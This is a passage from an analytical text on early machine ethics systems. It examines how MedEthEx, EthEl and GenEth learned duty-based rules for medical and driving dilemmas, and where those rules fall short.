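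The program worked with duty differentials, which are the better action's score on each duty minus the worse action's score. For the religious patient, the differentials are −2 − 2 = −4 for both nonmaleficence and beneficence, and 2 − (−1) = 3 for autonomy. A positive differential means that the duty favors the better action, so only autonomy favors it here.

| Patient | Better action | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
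|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious | Accept | −4 | −4 | 3 |
| Rumor | Accept | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Cancer | Try again | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Surgery | Try again | 0 | 4 | −2 |

These are the four positive cases. Swapping the two actions in each reverses every sign and gives the four negative cases, which the rule must not cover. For example, the negative of the religious case is (4, 4, −3).

### How the program found its clauses

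The program started with the rule that every action is preferable to every other, which covers all eight cases. This rule sets the minimum differential for each duty at −4, the lowest possible value. The program then built a clause around each positive case, making the clause as loose as possible without covering a negative case.

Anyone can repeat this by hand. Here is the clause for the cancer patient, whose differentials are (2, 2, −2):

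1. All three minimums start at −4. None of them may rise above the patient's own value, or the clause would no longer cover him.
2. The negative of the religious case is (4, 4, −3). It is higher than the cancer case on nonmaleficence and beneficence, so only the autonomy minimum can exclude it. That minimum rises to −2.
3. The negative of the rumor case is (0, 2, −2). It equals the cancer case on beneficence and autonomy, so only the nonmaleficence minimum can exclude it. That minimum rises to 1.
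4. The two remaining negatives have −2 and 0 for nonmaleficence and already fail. The beneficence minimum can stay at −4, which means that beneficence makes no difference to this clause.

The same method gives exactly the other three clauses that Anderson and colleagues published:

| Clause built around | Nonmaleficence at least | Beneficence at least | Autonomy at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious patient | any value | any value | 3 |
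| Rumor patient | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Cancer patient | 1 | any value | −2 |
| Surgery patient | any value | 3 | −2 |

One action is preferable to another if their differentials meet all three minimums of at least one clause. This means the doctor should try again if the patient's refusal is not fully autonomous and either some harm or a large loss of benefit is at stake. Otherwise, she should accept the refusal.

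To apply the rule to a new patient, the program subtracts one action's duty scores from the other's and checks whether the differentials meet the minimums of any clause. Anderson and Anderson, in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, describe another religious patient who refuses an antibiotic but whose illness is unlikely to have severe complications. The differentials for accepting the refusal are (−2, −2, 3), which meet the minimums of the religious clause, so the doctor should accept it. The differentials for trying again, (2, 2, −3), don't meet the minimums of any clause.

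### The 18 possible cases

In nine of the 18 possible cases, the refusal is fully autonomous. Accepting then has an autonomy differential of 3, so the religious clause covers all nine. The other nine divide as follows:

| Harm at stake | No benefit | Some benefit | Large benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Accept (rumor clause) | Accept (rumor clause) | Try again (surgery clause) |
| Some | Try again (cancer clause) | Try again (cancer clause) | Try again (cancer clause) |
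| Severe | Try again (cancer clause) | Try again (cancer clause) | Try again (cancer clause) |

If each case is counted once, the religious clause covers nine cases, the rumor clause two, the cancer clause six and the surgery clause one. The surgery clause also covers the two cases below it in the last column, but those are already among the cancer clause's six.

Four training cases were enough to settle the other 14, which Anderson and colleagues saw as support for their approach. This took less learning than it may seem, because 12 of the 14 follow from the training cases by what they call a commonsense inference: if an action is preferable in one case, it is also preferable in any case where every duty favors it at least as much. For example, if the doctor should accept a fully autonomous refusal that will probably kill the patient, she should also accept one with less at stake, which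 settles eight cases at once.

The program's form alone rules out most of the possible sets of answers. Each of the 18 cases could have either answer, which gives 2<sup>18</sup> = 262,144 possible sets. Only 175 remain if raising the harm or benefit at stake never changes "try again" to "accept", and making the refusal fully autonomous never changes "accept" to "try again". The four training answers reduce these to three.

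Those three sets differ only on patients whose refusal is not fully autonomous and whose treatment would prevent harm without improving their quality of life. A drug that lowers the risk of a stroke but does not make the patient feel better might be an example. The training cases don't determine the answer for these patients, and the program reached "try again" because it made the cancer clause as broad as possible. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that such extensions are somewhat speculative. They planned to correct a clause whenever a new case showed that it was too broad.

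The result also depended on which four patients they chose. If they had used the religious patient with the milder illness instead of the one who will probably die, the negative case would have been (2, 2, −3). Its beneficence differential is only 2, so the surgery clause's minimum of 3 would have excluded it without any condition on autonomy. The loosest surgery clause would then have required only a beneficence differential of at least 3, and it would have favored trying again with any patient who had a lot to gain. The religious clause would still have favored accepting every fully autonomous refusal. In three of the 18 cases, the two clauses would therefore have made each action preferable to the other. A fifth training case could fix this, but someone would first have to notice the problem.

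### Who confirmed the other answers

The correct answers came from a discussion of similar cases in *Deciding for Others*, a 1989 book by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and from the judgment of the team's own ethicist. Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, report that the consensus of ethicists verified the 14 answers, but they also say they assumed this consensus. They describe no panel that judged the cases separately and give no rate of agreement.

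This test is much weaker than an independent one. The same small team defined the scores, picked the training cases and decided what counted as a correct answer. The 14 test cases were combinations of scores, not new patients whom someone else had described and scored. The result shows that the rule fits the team's answers to 18 abstract cases, but it provides very little evidence of how the rule would perform in a hospital.

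Anderson and Anderson answered the objection that ethicists may not agree by arguing that most ethicists reject relativism, that disputes over issues such as abortion distract from widespread agreement elsewhere, and that machines should not act where there is no consensus. They also suggested that scoring a contentious case could at least reveal exactly what people disagree about. That seems right, since two ethicists who give different answers about the cancer patient can find out whether they score his situation differently or weigh the same scores differently. But the restriction on machines is only useful if someone measures where ethicists agree, and the team had not done so for its own 18 cases.

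Anderson and colleagues had also settled some questions when they scored the cases, before the program saw any of them. They count the cancer patient's loss of a few months of life both as some harm, because he will die sooner, and as a lost benefit, because he misses a somewhat longer life. If they had counted it only as a lost benefit, his scores would have been identical to those of the patient who believed the rumors. The two cases have opposite answers, so no rule based on these scores could have fitted both. The virus patient's untreated symptoms, by contrast, count only as a lost benefit. If they also counted as some harm, the doctor should try again under the learned rule.

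### Whether weights could have worked

The religious and cancer cases together rule out positive weights on the team's scale, and the other two training cases rule out negative weights. Let *n*, *b* and *a* again be the weights for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy. The rumor case requires *a* > *b*, and the surgery case requires 2*b* > *a*, so 2*b* > *b*. This means *b* must be positive, and so must *a*, which is greater. The cancer case requires *n* + *b* > *a*, and the religious case requires 3*a* > 4(*n* + *b*). Together they require 3*a* > 4*a*, which is impossible if *a* is positive.

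However, a different spacing of the scores removes the problem. Suppose that accepting a fully autonomous refusal scores 20 instead of 2, and everything else stays the same. Weights of 1.5 for nonmaleficence, 0.75 for beneficence and 1 for autonomy then give the team's answer in all 18 cases. Anderson and colleagues did not make this calculation, but it is easy to check:

- If the refusal is fully autonomous, accepting has an autonomy differential of 21. At most, harm and benefit count against it by 4 × 1.5 + 4 × 0.75 = 9, so accepting always wins.
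- If the refusal is not fully autonomous, autonomy favors accepting by 2. Some harm favors trying again by 3 and a large benefit also favors it by 3, so either is enough. Some benefit alone favors it by only 1.5, so accepting wins.

The number 20 is not special, since any score above 8 works with these weights. One could fairly object that such a score is just a strict priority for full autonomy presented as a weight, but the learned rule contains the same priority, because its religious clause applies regardless of harm or benefit. The proof therefore shows that weights fail on an evenly spaced scale from −2 to 2, but not that they cannot capture the relationship between the duties.

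Clauses still have an advantage over weights because they need only the order of the levels. With weights, someone has to say how many times more respect a fully autonomous refusal deserves than a partly autonomous one, and the team had no basis for that number.

Some later researchers still used numerical weights. In *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, Meier, Hein and colleagues describe an advisory program based on the same three principles. It uses fuzzy cognitive maps, which are networks of concepts joined by weighted links. They trained it on clinical cases.

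### Why the team chose inductive logic programming

Anderson and colleagues gave several reasons for using ILP. They did not know what properties the relation between duties would have. For example, it might not be transitive, in which case action A could be preferable to B, and B to C, without A being preferable to C. ILP could express such unusual relations, and it made commonsense background knowledge easy to add and consult. It also produced if-then rules that a program could check for contradictions.

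MedEthEx needed very little of this power. Its clauses contain only minimums for three numbers, and transitivity never matters when each case has just two actions. Checking for contradictions is more useful, and it exposes a limit of the learned rule. Suppose two actions are equal in harm and autonomy, but one offers slightly more benefit. The differentials are (0, 1, 0) in one direction and (0, −1, 0) in the other. Both meet the minimums of the rumor clause, so each action counts as preferable to the other. This cannot happen in MedEthEx's own dilemma, where the actions always differ on autonomy by 2 or 3 points, but the team hoped to try the rule on other dilemmas with the same duties.

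None of these reasons clearly rules out a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of questions. Three questions are enough to give the team's answer in all 18 cases: Is the refusal fully autonomous? If not, is any harm at stake? If not, is the possible benefit large? This tree is also easier to read than four sets of minimums.

Learning the tree from only four patients would have been harder. A common type of tree learner begins with the question that best separates the answers, which for these patients is the question about harm. The answer is "accept" for the patient facing severe harm and "try again" for the patient facing some harm, so only the two patients facing no harm need another question, about benefit. The tree would fit all four patients without a question about autonomy, and doctors who followed it would accept every refusal that is likely to be fatal.

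MedEthEx avoided this mistake because its clauses could contain only minimums, so greater harm could never weaken the case for trying again. This restriction is sensible and explains much of the program's success with so few examples. But it is a moral assumption that the builders supplied, and a tree learner could have used it too.

### Guarini's neural network

A neural network could probably have learned the 18 answers as well, but it would not have produced a rule for a doctor to read. The philosopher Marcello Guarini worked on this problem at the same time. Jonathan Dancy, who believes that people can tell right from wrong without general principles, had suggested that neural networks might show how they learn to do it. Guarini (2006) tested this suggestion in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases*.

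According to Wallach, Guarini trained his network on 22 short cases. A case in which Jack kills Jill and innocent lives are saved counted as permissible, but one in which he kills her and makes a lot of money did not. The network then classified 38 further cases relatively well, but it was sensitive to its training cases and could become biased for or against one sex unless Jack and Jill appeared in exactly matching cases.

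Guarini later described a version of the network in more detail. The network receives each phrase of a case, such as "Jill", "kills" or a motive, as eight numbers. A layer of 24 units combines these numbers with a copy of its own previous state, so the network builds a representation of the whole case one phrase at a time. The network's target output is 1 for a permissible action and −1 for an impermissible one. It learned much better when it classified the unfinished case after each phrase instead of only at the end. Guarini trained this version on 59 cases and tested it on 267.

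Guarini had to analyze the 24 units statistically to find out how the network distinguished the cases. *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (Guarini, 2013) discusses a case modeled on abortion after rape, in which Jill kills Jack to free herself from an imposed burden. The network classified it as impermissible, although its internal representation of the case was closer to those of the permissible cases. According to Guarini, several features counted in favor of the action, but killing outweighed them. This closely resembles Ross's account of conflicting duties and suggests that even a network without explicit principles may rely on something similar to them.

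But the network could not output those reasons, and Guarini found that reclassifying cases was more problematic than classifying them. MedEthEx has the advantage that a doctor who disagrees with its advice can see which clause produced it and which score would have to change, and an ethicist can object to a particular minimum.

The contrast is less fair as a comparison of learning ability, because MedEthEx was given numbers that already encoded which action each duty favored and how strongly, while Guarini's network received motives and consequences and had to learn whether they counted for or against an action.

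### Whether the program found a new ethical principle

Anderson and Anderson acknowledged that the rule was implicit in the judgments of ethicists but believed that it "has never before been explicitly stated". They offered it as evidence that machine learning can discover new and useful principles in ethics.

Nobody may have written down this exact rule before, although the team did not report a search of the literature. But much of the rule's novelty comes from the scoring scheme, since nobody would have stated a principle in terms of these three-level scales before they were invented. A person can read the rule from a table of the 18 answers in a few minutes. The program found the pattern without seeing the full table, but its builders strongly influenced which patterns it could find. They also had to translate the program's four sets of minimums into a sentence about patients.

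In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, Guarini (2010) gives a more modest assessment. He notes that the learning method produced a surveyable principle, meaning one short and simple enough for people to reason with consciously, but only in a very limited domain.

Anderson and colleagues also argued that the rule supports Ross's view that nonmaleficence is more binding than beneficence, because some harm is enough to justify trying again, whereas some benefit is not. The training cases do not establish this, because a rule that treats the two duties equally also fits the rumor, cancer and surgery patients. For refusals that are not fully autonomous, this rule gives one point each for some harm and some benefit, and two each for severe harm and a large benefit. The doctor tries again if the total is at least two. The two rules disagree in only one of the 18 cases, in which some harm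 but no benefit is at stake.

The support for Ross therefore depends on the team's answer to that single case, which was not among the training examples. Even if the answer is correct, it concerns a different distinction from Ross's. He compared injuring people with failing to help them, but MedEthEx also counts failing to prevent harm as a violation of nonmaleficence.

Writing the rule down is still useful because it makes gaps easier to find. Suppose the doctor follows the program's advice and talks to the cancer patient again, but the patient still believes he is free of cancer and refuses treatment. His scores have not changed, so the program will again advise her to try to change his mind. It will do so even after ten conversations, because none of the three scores depends on how many times she has tried.

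## How EthEl decided when to remind a patient and when to notify a doctor

EthEl, short for "ETHical ELdercare system", acted without waiting for anyone's approval, unlike MedEthEx, which gave a doctor advice that the doctor could ignore. EthEl reminded a patient to take medication, and if he refused, it either accepted the refusal or notified an overseer, usually a doctor. Anderson and Anderson presented the system in *ETHEL* (2008), at a symposium on AI in eldercare. They also explained its calculations in a chapter of *Advanced Computational Intelligence Paradigms in Healthcare* (2008), edited by Margarita Sordo, Sachin Vaidya and Lakhmi Jain.

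The Andersons thought even the timing of reminders was an ethical matter. Reminding a patient too often intrudes on his autonomy, but he may come to harm without enough reminders. Calling the doctor too early takes her away from other patients.

Once the doctor had set it up, EthEl had to update the duty scores itself as time passed because, unlike an advisor that can ask its user questions, it had nobody to ask.

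### From the doctor's instructions to changing scores

For each medication, the doctor entered five things:

- when the patient should take it
- the most harm that could result from missing it (none, some or considerable)
- how many hours it would take for that harm to occur
- the most good the medication could do
- how many hours it would take for that benefit to be lost

The program scored harm and benefit from 0 to 2 and divided each score by its number of hours to get an hourly rate of change. For example, considerable harm (a score of 2) after six hours gives a rate of one-third of a point per hour.

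The doctor entered nothing about autonomy, so the program inferred it from the other two duties, on the theory that the more a patient loses by refusing, the more reason to doubt that his decision is fully autonomous. If the possible harm was greater than the possible benefit, the autonomy scores changed at the same rate as harm. Otherwise they changed at the average of the rates for harm and benefit.

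All the actions started at 0 for nonmaleficence and beneficence, because nothing had been lost yet. They differed on autonomy:

| Action | Starting autonomy score | Changes over time |
|---|---|---|
| Remind | −1 | Harm and benefit scores rise; autonomy stays the same |
| Don't remind | 2 | All three scores fall |
| Notify the doctor | −2 | All three scores rise |
| Accept the refusal | 2 | All three scores fall |

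Notifying the doctor started with a lower value than reminding the patient because the Andersons considered notifying a serious violation of the patient's autonomy and reminding only a minor one.

### A dose missed at noon

Suppose a patient should take a drug at noon, and that without it he would suffer considerable harm and lose a considerable benefit after six hours. All three rates are then one-third of a point per hour. EthEl reminds him at noon, but he keeps refusing. The scores below are for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy, in that order.

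| Time | Notify | Accept | Differentials for notifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | 0, 0, −2 | 0, 0, 2 | 0, 0, −4 |
| 1:30 | 0.5, 0.5, −1.5 | −0.5, −0.5, 1.5 | 1, 1, −3 |
| 3:00 | 1, 1, −1 | −1, −1, 1 | 2, 2, −2 |

EthEl used the decision principle that MedEthEx had learned. The clause that applies here requires a differential of at least 1 for nonmaleficence and at least −2 for autonomy. Nonmaleficence reaches the required level at 1:30 and autonomy at 3:00, so EthEl notifies the doctor at 3:00, halfway to the maximum harm. By then the scores are the same as those of the cancer patient in MedEthEx's training cases.

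EthEl used the same principle to decide when to repeat a reminder, checking every five minutes. At the original rates, a second reminder would not be due until 3:00, when EthEl notifies the doctor. The Andersons therefore made the scores for reminding and not reminding change faster. They set the number of reminders the patient should get to the harm score plus two, or the benefit score plus one if no harm was possible, and multiplied the rates by that number. In this example the number is four, so the scores change four times as fast and another reminder is due after 45 minutes.

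The Andersons ran EthEl with four combinations of harm and benefit. Each run started at noon, and harm and benefit were each set to reach their maximum after six hours. The times below follow from the Andersons' formulas, assuming that the reminder scores start again after each reminder and that all scores stop changing after six hours. These times fit the chapter's descriptions of all four runs.

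| Possible harm | Possible benefit | Reminders | Doctor notified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considerable | Considerable | 12:00, 12:45, 1:30, 2:15 | 3:00 |
| Some | Considerable | 12:00, 1:20, 2:40 | 4:00 |
| Some | Some | 12:00, 2:00, 4:00 | 6:00 |
| None | Some | 12:00, 6:00 | Never |

EthEl sensibly reminds the patient more often and notifies the doctor sooner when the patient has more to lose, but other inputs can reverse this pattern. If missing a drug would cause considerable harm after six hours and the loss of some benefit after 24 hours, EthEl notifies the doctor at 3:00. If the possible benefit is considerable instead, harm no longer exceeds benefit, so the program averages the two rates. The autonomy scores then change more slowly, and EthEl waits until 4:50, although the patient has more to lose. The Andersons describe their numbers and calculations as assumptions that made the prototype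 easier to build, so this fault in a first version could be repaired.

### Using the principle for a new dilemma

The Andersons justified reusing the principle by noting that both dilemmas involve the same three duties. They treated notifying the doctor as the counterpart of trying again to change the patient's mind. The principle favors challenging a refusal that is not fully autonomous if any harm or a large benefit is at stake.

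MedEthEx asked its user questions to find out whether a refusal was fully autonomous, but EthEl relied only on elapsed time and the doctor's estimates. If the religious patient refused his antibiotic, EthEl could not take his reasons into account. It would treat his refusal as less and less autonomous and eventually notify the doctor, although MedEthEx would advise accepting his decision.

This is less serious than it would be if EthEl could force the drug on him. The doctor may already know about the patient's beliefs or can ask him about them. Still, the Andersons scored notification as a serious violation of autonomy, and EthEl notifies the doctor based only on evidence of harm. The principle was supposed to weigh harm against autonomy, but in EthEl a greater harm also reduces the weight given to autonomy.

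With the new scores, the rule also has a gap. In the noon example, its four published clauses favor neither action between 1:30 and 3:00. At 2:15, the differentials for accepting the refusal are (−1.5, −1.5, 2.5). Neither these nor the differentials for notifying meet the minimums of any clause. MedEthEx never had this problem because its scores were whole numbers, while EthEl's can be fractions that fall between them. Presumably EthEl kept accepting the refusal until the rule favored notifying.

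That makes waiting the default, which is also a moral choice. Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, make a similar point against the Andersons' view that machines should not act where ethicists disagree. They argue that a machine may face situations in which it has to choose, and that not choosing is itself a choice. This applies directly to EthEl, because doing nothing is one of its options and the patient may be harmed while it waits.

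Hooker and Kim also object to the scoring of autonomy. They imagine a company that uses false testimony to send a manager to prison and raise its share price. If 10,000 shareholders benefit, they argue, the Andersons would have to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001 to get the right answer, but with one shareholder −2 would be enough. This would be a good objection to a program that added up its scores, but no clause in EthEl's principle allows an autonomy differential below −2. If betraying the manager scores −2 and respecting her scores 2, the differential is −4, so no clause permits the betrayal, however many shareholders benefit.

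Misselhorn (2019), in *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, criticizes the Andersons' system for not considering the values of the individual patient. Some old people are afraid that something will happen to them and would welcome frequent checks, while others would find the same checks annoying. EthEl gives both the same schedule if they take the same drug and face the same risks. Misselhorn proposes a robot that first asks its user to choose between options in various scenarios and then adapts to the answers. She had not built it, but EthEl's formulas would allow something similar, such as a slower autonomy rate for a patient who wants to be left alone.

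### Whether a timer would do the same

A programmer could reproduce EthEl's behavior without using duties. When the possible harm is greater than the possible benefit, EthEl's wait before notifying the doctor is the number of hours until maximum harm divided by the harm score. If maximum harm would occur after six hours, EthEl waits three hours for considerable harm (a score of 2) and six hours for some harm (a score of 1). A timer using this formula would notify the doctor at the same time as EthEl, and a few more lines of code would cover the other cases and the reminders, so one could reasonably ask what the ethical principle adds.

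The Andersons argue that the principle justifies when EthEl reminds the patient and when it notifies the doctor. Reminder systems already existed, and the more advanced ones took account of what the patient was doing, but not of any duties towards him. A designer could have such a system call the doctor at the first refusal. EthEl's thresholds come from a principle based on ethicists' judgments about particular cases, not just from a programmer's convenience. In *Robot Be Good* (*Scientific American*, 2010), the Andersons add that a robot with a principle can cite it to justify its behavior when asked, and can apply it to situations its designers did not foresee.

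This answer works fairly well for the thresholds. The minimums of 1 and −2 come from the learned rule, and a critic can trace them to the cancer patient and dispute the verdict on his case. The answer does not work for the speed at which the scores approach those thresholds, because the Andersons chose that speed themselves. It is weakest for the reminders, because they decided how many to give and then scaled the scores to match. The only reason available to EthEl for giving four reminders instead of three is their formula, which they call a reasonable first pass.

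The advantage in unforeseen situations exists in principle, since a medication timer cannot decide about anything else. But EthEl also made decisions only about medication. In the article's imaginary example of a robot explaining itself, the robot gives the television remote to one resident and tells another that this is fair because she watched her favorite show the day before.

Michael Anderson gave a different argument for giving reminder robots some ethics. In *Machine Ethics Panel at the AAAI 2008 Fall Symposium* (2008), a Moral Machines blog post, he describes a video of a simple robot that sets and gives reminders. The robot asks a woman to show it her empty pill box and lectures her on the importance of her medication while a relative watches over the internet, possibly without her knowledge. It also promises to tell her when her favorite television show starts. When it does, she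 has guests and sends it away, and it replies, "You don't love me anymore."

These are good examples of how a simple machine can treat someone badly, but EthEl's principle would not have prevented most of them, because they concern privacy, promises, deception and how the robot talks to her, none of which EthEl represented. The principle could only have changed when the robot reminded her and whether it involved someone else.

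### EthEl on a Nao robot

By 2010 the Andersons had programmed the principle into Nao, a toddler-sized humanoid made by the French company Aldebaran Robotics. According to the Scientific American article, the robot could find a patient, walk towards him, bring him the medication, talk with him in natural language and email the overseer. It used the same five inputs as the 2008 prototype. The learning took place while the Andersons were designing the software, and the robot did not change its principle as it worked.

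The article does not explain how Nao recognized the patient or how much of his speech it understood. The decision program needed little speech input, since its flow chart labels the patient's replies only as "OK" and "later". The chart also shows no check that he has swallowed the drug. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) makes this problem explicit. It credits the medication dilemma to the Andersons and simulates a version in which a resident postpones one reminder and acknowledges the next, but the robot detects that the medication has not been taken.

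The publicity in 2010 included a video and a University of Connecticut press release, Buckley and Eckhardt's *The ethical robot*. AZoRobotics, a trade news site, reported that Nao could walk on tabletops and grasp pill bottles. According to the site, the robot backs off if a patient refuses a painkiller, but it may insist or report him if he cannot survive without the drug. Students were working on a separate project to have Nao recognize sounds such as a patient's cry for help.

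Some of the behavior in the *Scientific American* article was still imaginary. The article describes a typical day for a full version of EthEl, which offers residents drinks, fetches a nurse for someone in distress and returns to its charger when its batteries run low. The Andersons say that such a robot would need a more complicated principle. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (2018) describes a robot they later built with Vincent Berenz to handle several tasks.

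### The first ethical robot?

The Andersons wrote that, to their knowledge, Nao was the first robot to rely on an ethical principle to determine its actions. The press release went further and said they had done something new by programming a robot to behave ethically. *EthEl*, a page by Franz, the company that sold the programming system they used, also called Nao the first robot with an ethical principle but omitted "to our knowledge".

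The claim about behaving ethically is too broad to test, because a robot that stops before it hits someone also behaves well, even if its program contains nothing about ethics. The Andersons' claim is narrower, because it requires a physical robot that consults an explicit ethical rule. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey of the field, includes two possible rivals, a home service robot and a logic of divine commands for military robots, but describes both as proposals. The narrower claim may be true, though it is hard to rule out an obscure earlier robot.

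Even if Nao was first, that did not mean the problem was solved. In Robohub's *Ethical robots* (2013), a roboticist who had recently changed his mind about whether robots could be ethical still called building even a minimally ethical one a huge technical challenge. Most of Nao's ethical content had also existed since MedEthEx, and the robot added a way to act on it.

There is no published evidence that a patient, clinician or care home ever used EthEl, and no trial of it seems to have taken place. The four runs that started at noon show that the program followed its formulas, but not whether doctors would agree with the times, patients would tolerate the reminders or anyone would take more of their medication. The Andersons called their results preliminary, and in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019) they still referred to an eldercare robot that they "have been developing".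 Michael Anderson told Franz that the work with Nao was preliminary to GenEth, a more general program that would learn the duties as well as the principle.

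## How GenEth built duties and rules in dialogue with an ethicist

MedEthEx could learn only how to balance three duties, and its builders had chosen both the duties and their scales. GenEth, the Andersons' next program, got both from an ethicist through a dialogue that covered one case at a time. It started with only a general scheme in which actions have ethically relevant features, each feature is present or absent to some degree, and each comes with a duty to minimize or maximize it.

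Anderson and Anderson (2014) presented GenEth as a tool for writing ethical principles for machines in any domain, and offered a Mac version as a free download. They did not want to bias the learning towards duties they had picked themselves. They also expected different machines to need different duties, since staying in lane matters for a car but not for a robot that brings medication.

### How contradictions led to new duties

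An earlier paper with the same title, Anderson and Anderson's *GENETH*, follows a dialogue about a decision EthEl also had to make, whether to notify an overseer when a patient refuses medication. The ethicist enters four cases:

1. The patient will come to harm without the drug, and the ethicist's verdict is to notify. She names harm as a feature of not notifying. The program proposes a duty to minimize harm, and when she confirms it, scores notifying as +1 and not notifying as −1.
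2. The drug would only make the patient a little more comfortable, and the verdict is not to notify. She names benefit as the feature. Because the better action lacks it, the program proposes a duty to minimize benefit. She rejects this, so the program changes the duty to maximizing benefit. Now the better action does no better than the other on any duty, which the program does not allow, so it asks for another feature. She adds respect for autonomy and goes back to score the first case for it too.
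3. The drug would relieve debilitating symptoms, and the verdict is to notify. The scores are the same as in the second case but the verdict is the opposite. The program asks her to change one of the verdicts or find a difference between the cases. She widens the scale for benefit, so that this case scores +2 and −2 where the second scored +1 and −1.
4. The drug would again bring only a little comfort, but the patient doesn't respond to the reminder at all. The verdict is to notify, which contradicts the second case. This time she adds a new feature, interaction with the patient.

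After the third case, GenEth had learned three clauses. One action was preferable to the other if its differential was at least 1 for harm, or at least 3 for benefit, or if it met all of the following minimums: −1 for harm, −3 for benefit and −1 for autonomy. MedEthEx had built the same clauses around the cancer, surgery and rumor patients. The Andersons counted this as a first validation of GenEth, which had arrived at the earlier principle without being given that principle's duties or scales.

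The match is only partial. MedEthEx's clause for the religious patient is missing because autonomy has just two levels in this dialogue, and neither marks a refusal as fully autonomous. The Andersons say in a footnote that the reminder dilemma did not need a wider range. They also knew which duties and levels they were trying to recover when they chose the cases. The dialogue therefore shows that GenEth could reach a known answer, but an ethicist would have a harder time with an unfamiliar dilemma.

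Asking the ethicist how two cases differ is still an improvement on MedEthEx. She has to explain why she treats similar cases differently, as a casuist would. She can also withdraw a verdict, which brings the method closer to Rawls's reflective equilibrium.

However, the program only detected that some difference was needed, and the ethicist had to decide which one. She could have resolved the fourth case without a new duty by saying that notifying the overseer does not violate a silent patient's autonomy, because he has made no decision. Under the resulting rule, the system would notify the overseer about a silent patient only if he had something to lose by missing the drug, whereas with the interaction duty it does so for every silent patient.

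An ethicist could also protect a mistaken verdict from contradiction by inventing a feature to explain it. GenEth left the ethicist to decide what counted as a suitable ethical feature, and Dennis and Fisher (2018) point out in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* that researchers do not understand what makes a feature suitable.

### Six driving cases

In the 2014 paper's main example, a car's automated control must either take over or leave the driver in charge when the driver is speeding, drifting out of the lane or about to hit something. Over six cases, the dialogue produced five duties: prevent collisions, stay in lane, respect the driver's autonomy, keep to the speed limit and prevent imminent harm to people.

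As in MedEthEx, GenEth represented a case as a list of duty differentials. In the first case, there is an object ahead and the driver has already moved into a clear lane. Whether or not the system takes control, the car avoids the object and is out of its original lane, so the two actions score the same on collision avoidance and lane keeping. They differ only on autonomy, where leaving the driver in charge scores 1 and taking control scores −1, for a differential of 2.

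| Case | Better action | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | Leave | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. The driver weaves in and out of the lane with nothing ahead | Take over | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. The driver speeds to take a passenger to a hospital | Leave | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 4. The driver brakes for a bale of hay with another vehicle close behind | Take over | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
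| 5. The driver greatly exceeds the speed limit for no apparent reason | Take over | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| 6. The driver is about to hit a person and has not braked | Take over | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

Some of these scores are strange. Hitting a person counts as −1 for harm, while being hit from behind in the fourth case counts as −2. The learned rule happens to treat the two alike, but a later case that depended on the difference could be judged wrongly.

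The program used inductive logic programming, as MedEthEx had, to learn a rule from these cases and their negatives. Under this rule, action *a*<sub>1</sub> is preferable to *a*<sub>2</sub> if at least one clause *j* satisfies Δ*d*<sub>*i*</sub> ≥ *v*<sub>*i,j*</sub> for every duty *i*, where Δ*d*<sub>*i*</sub> is the differential for that duty and *v*<sub>*i,j*</sub> is the clause's minimum for it.

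The Andersons describe how the rule developed over the first four cases:

1. The first case involves only collision, lane and autonomy. All three minimums start at −2, the lowest possible value, so the rule accepts everything. The negative case has −2 for autonomy. Raising the autonomy minimum to −1 excludes it.
2. The weaving driver has −2 for autonomy, so the rule wrongly rejects this case. It also wrongly accepts the negative, which has 2 for autonomy. The program excludes the negative by adding a lane minimum of −1 to the existing clause, and covers the weaving driver with a second clause that requires at least 1 for lane.
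3. The hospital case introduces the duties about speed and harm. The existing rule already covers it and rejects its negative, so nothing changes.
4. The bale of hay requires wider scales for collision and harm. Its negative passes the first clause, so the program adds a harm minimum of −3 to that clause. A third clause, requiring at least 1 for collision, covers the case itself.

After all six cases, the rule had five clauses. The last column lists every case that meets each clause's minimums.

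| Clause | Minimum differentials | Cases covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lane 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Collision 1 | 4 |
| 3 | Harm 1 | 3, 4, 6 |
| 4 | Speed 1, harm −1 | 5 |
| 5 | Lane −1, autonomy −1, speed −1, harm −1 | 1 |

The Andersons' text assigns the first case to clause 4 and the fifth to clause 5, but by the printed minimums, the first satisfies clause 5 and the fifth satisfies clause 4. The rule still covers all six cases and excludes every negative case. The reversed hospital case comes closest to satisfying the rule. Its 2 for speed is enough for clause 4, but its −2 for harm is below the clause's minimum for harm.

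The check also shows that the collision clause is redundant, because the harm clause already covers the bale of hay. The speed minimum in clause 5 is stricter than the cases require. It is needed only to exclude the reverse of the fifth case, which has −4 for speed, so a minimum of −3 would have been enough.

That second detail affects a driver who is slightly over the limit. If mild speeding scores 1 point each way, as it does on the trip to the hospital, the differentials for leaving the driver in charge are 2 for autonomy, −2 for speed and 0 for the rest. These values don't satisfy the published clause 5, and under clause 4 the control should take over. With a minimum of −3, they would satisfy clause 5, and the rule would favor both actions at once.

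### Two clauses that disagree

The published rule favors both actions at once in a more serious case. Suppose a person steps into the road, the driver keeps straight on, and the control could take over and swerve into the next lane. Swerving scores −1 for lane, 1 for harm and −1 for autonomy. Leaving the driver in charge scores 1 for lane, −1 for harm and 1 for autonomy. Both actions score 0 for collision and speed, as in the sixth case, which also involves a pedestrian.

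- Leaving the driver in charge has a lane differential of 2, so clause 1 makes it preferable to swerving.
- Swerving has a harm differential of 2, so clause 3 makes it preferable to leaving the driver in charge.

The rule therefore ranks hitting the person above sparing them, and vice versa. The program could justify either choice with a clause and a precedent, using the case of the weaving driver for staying in lane and the sixth case for swerving.

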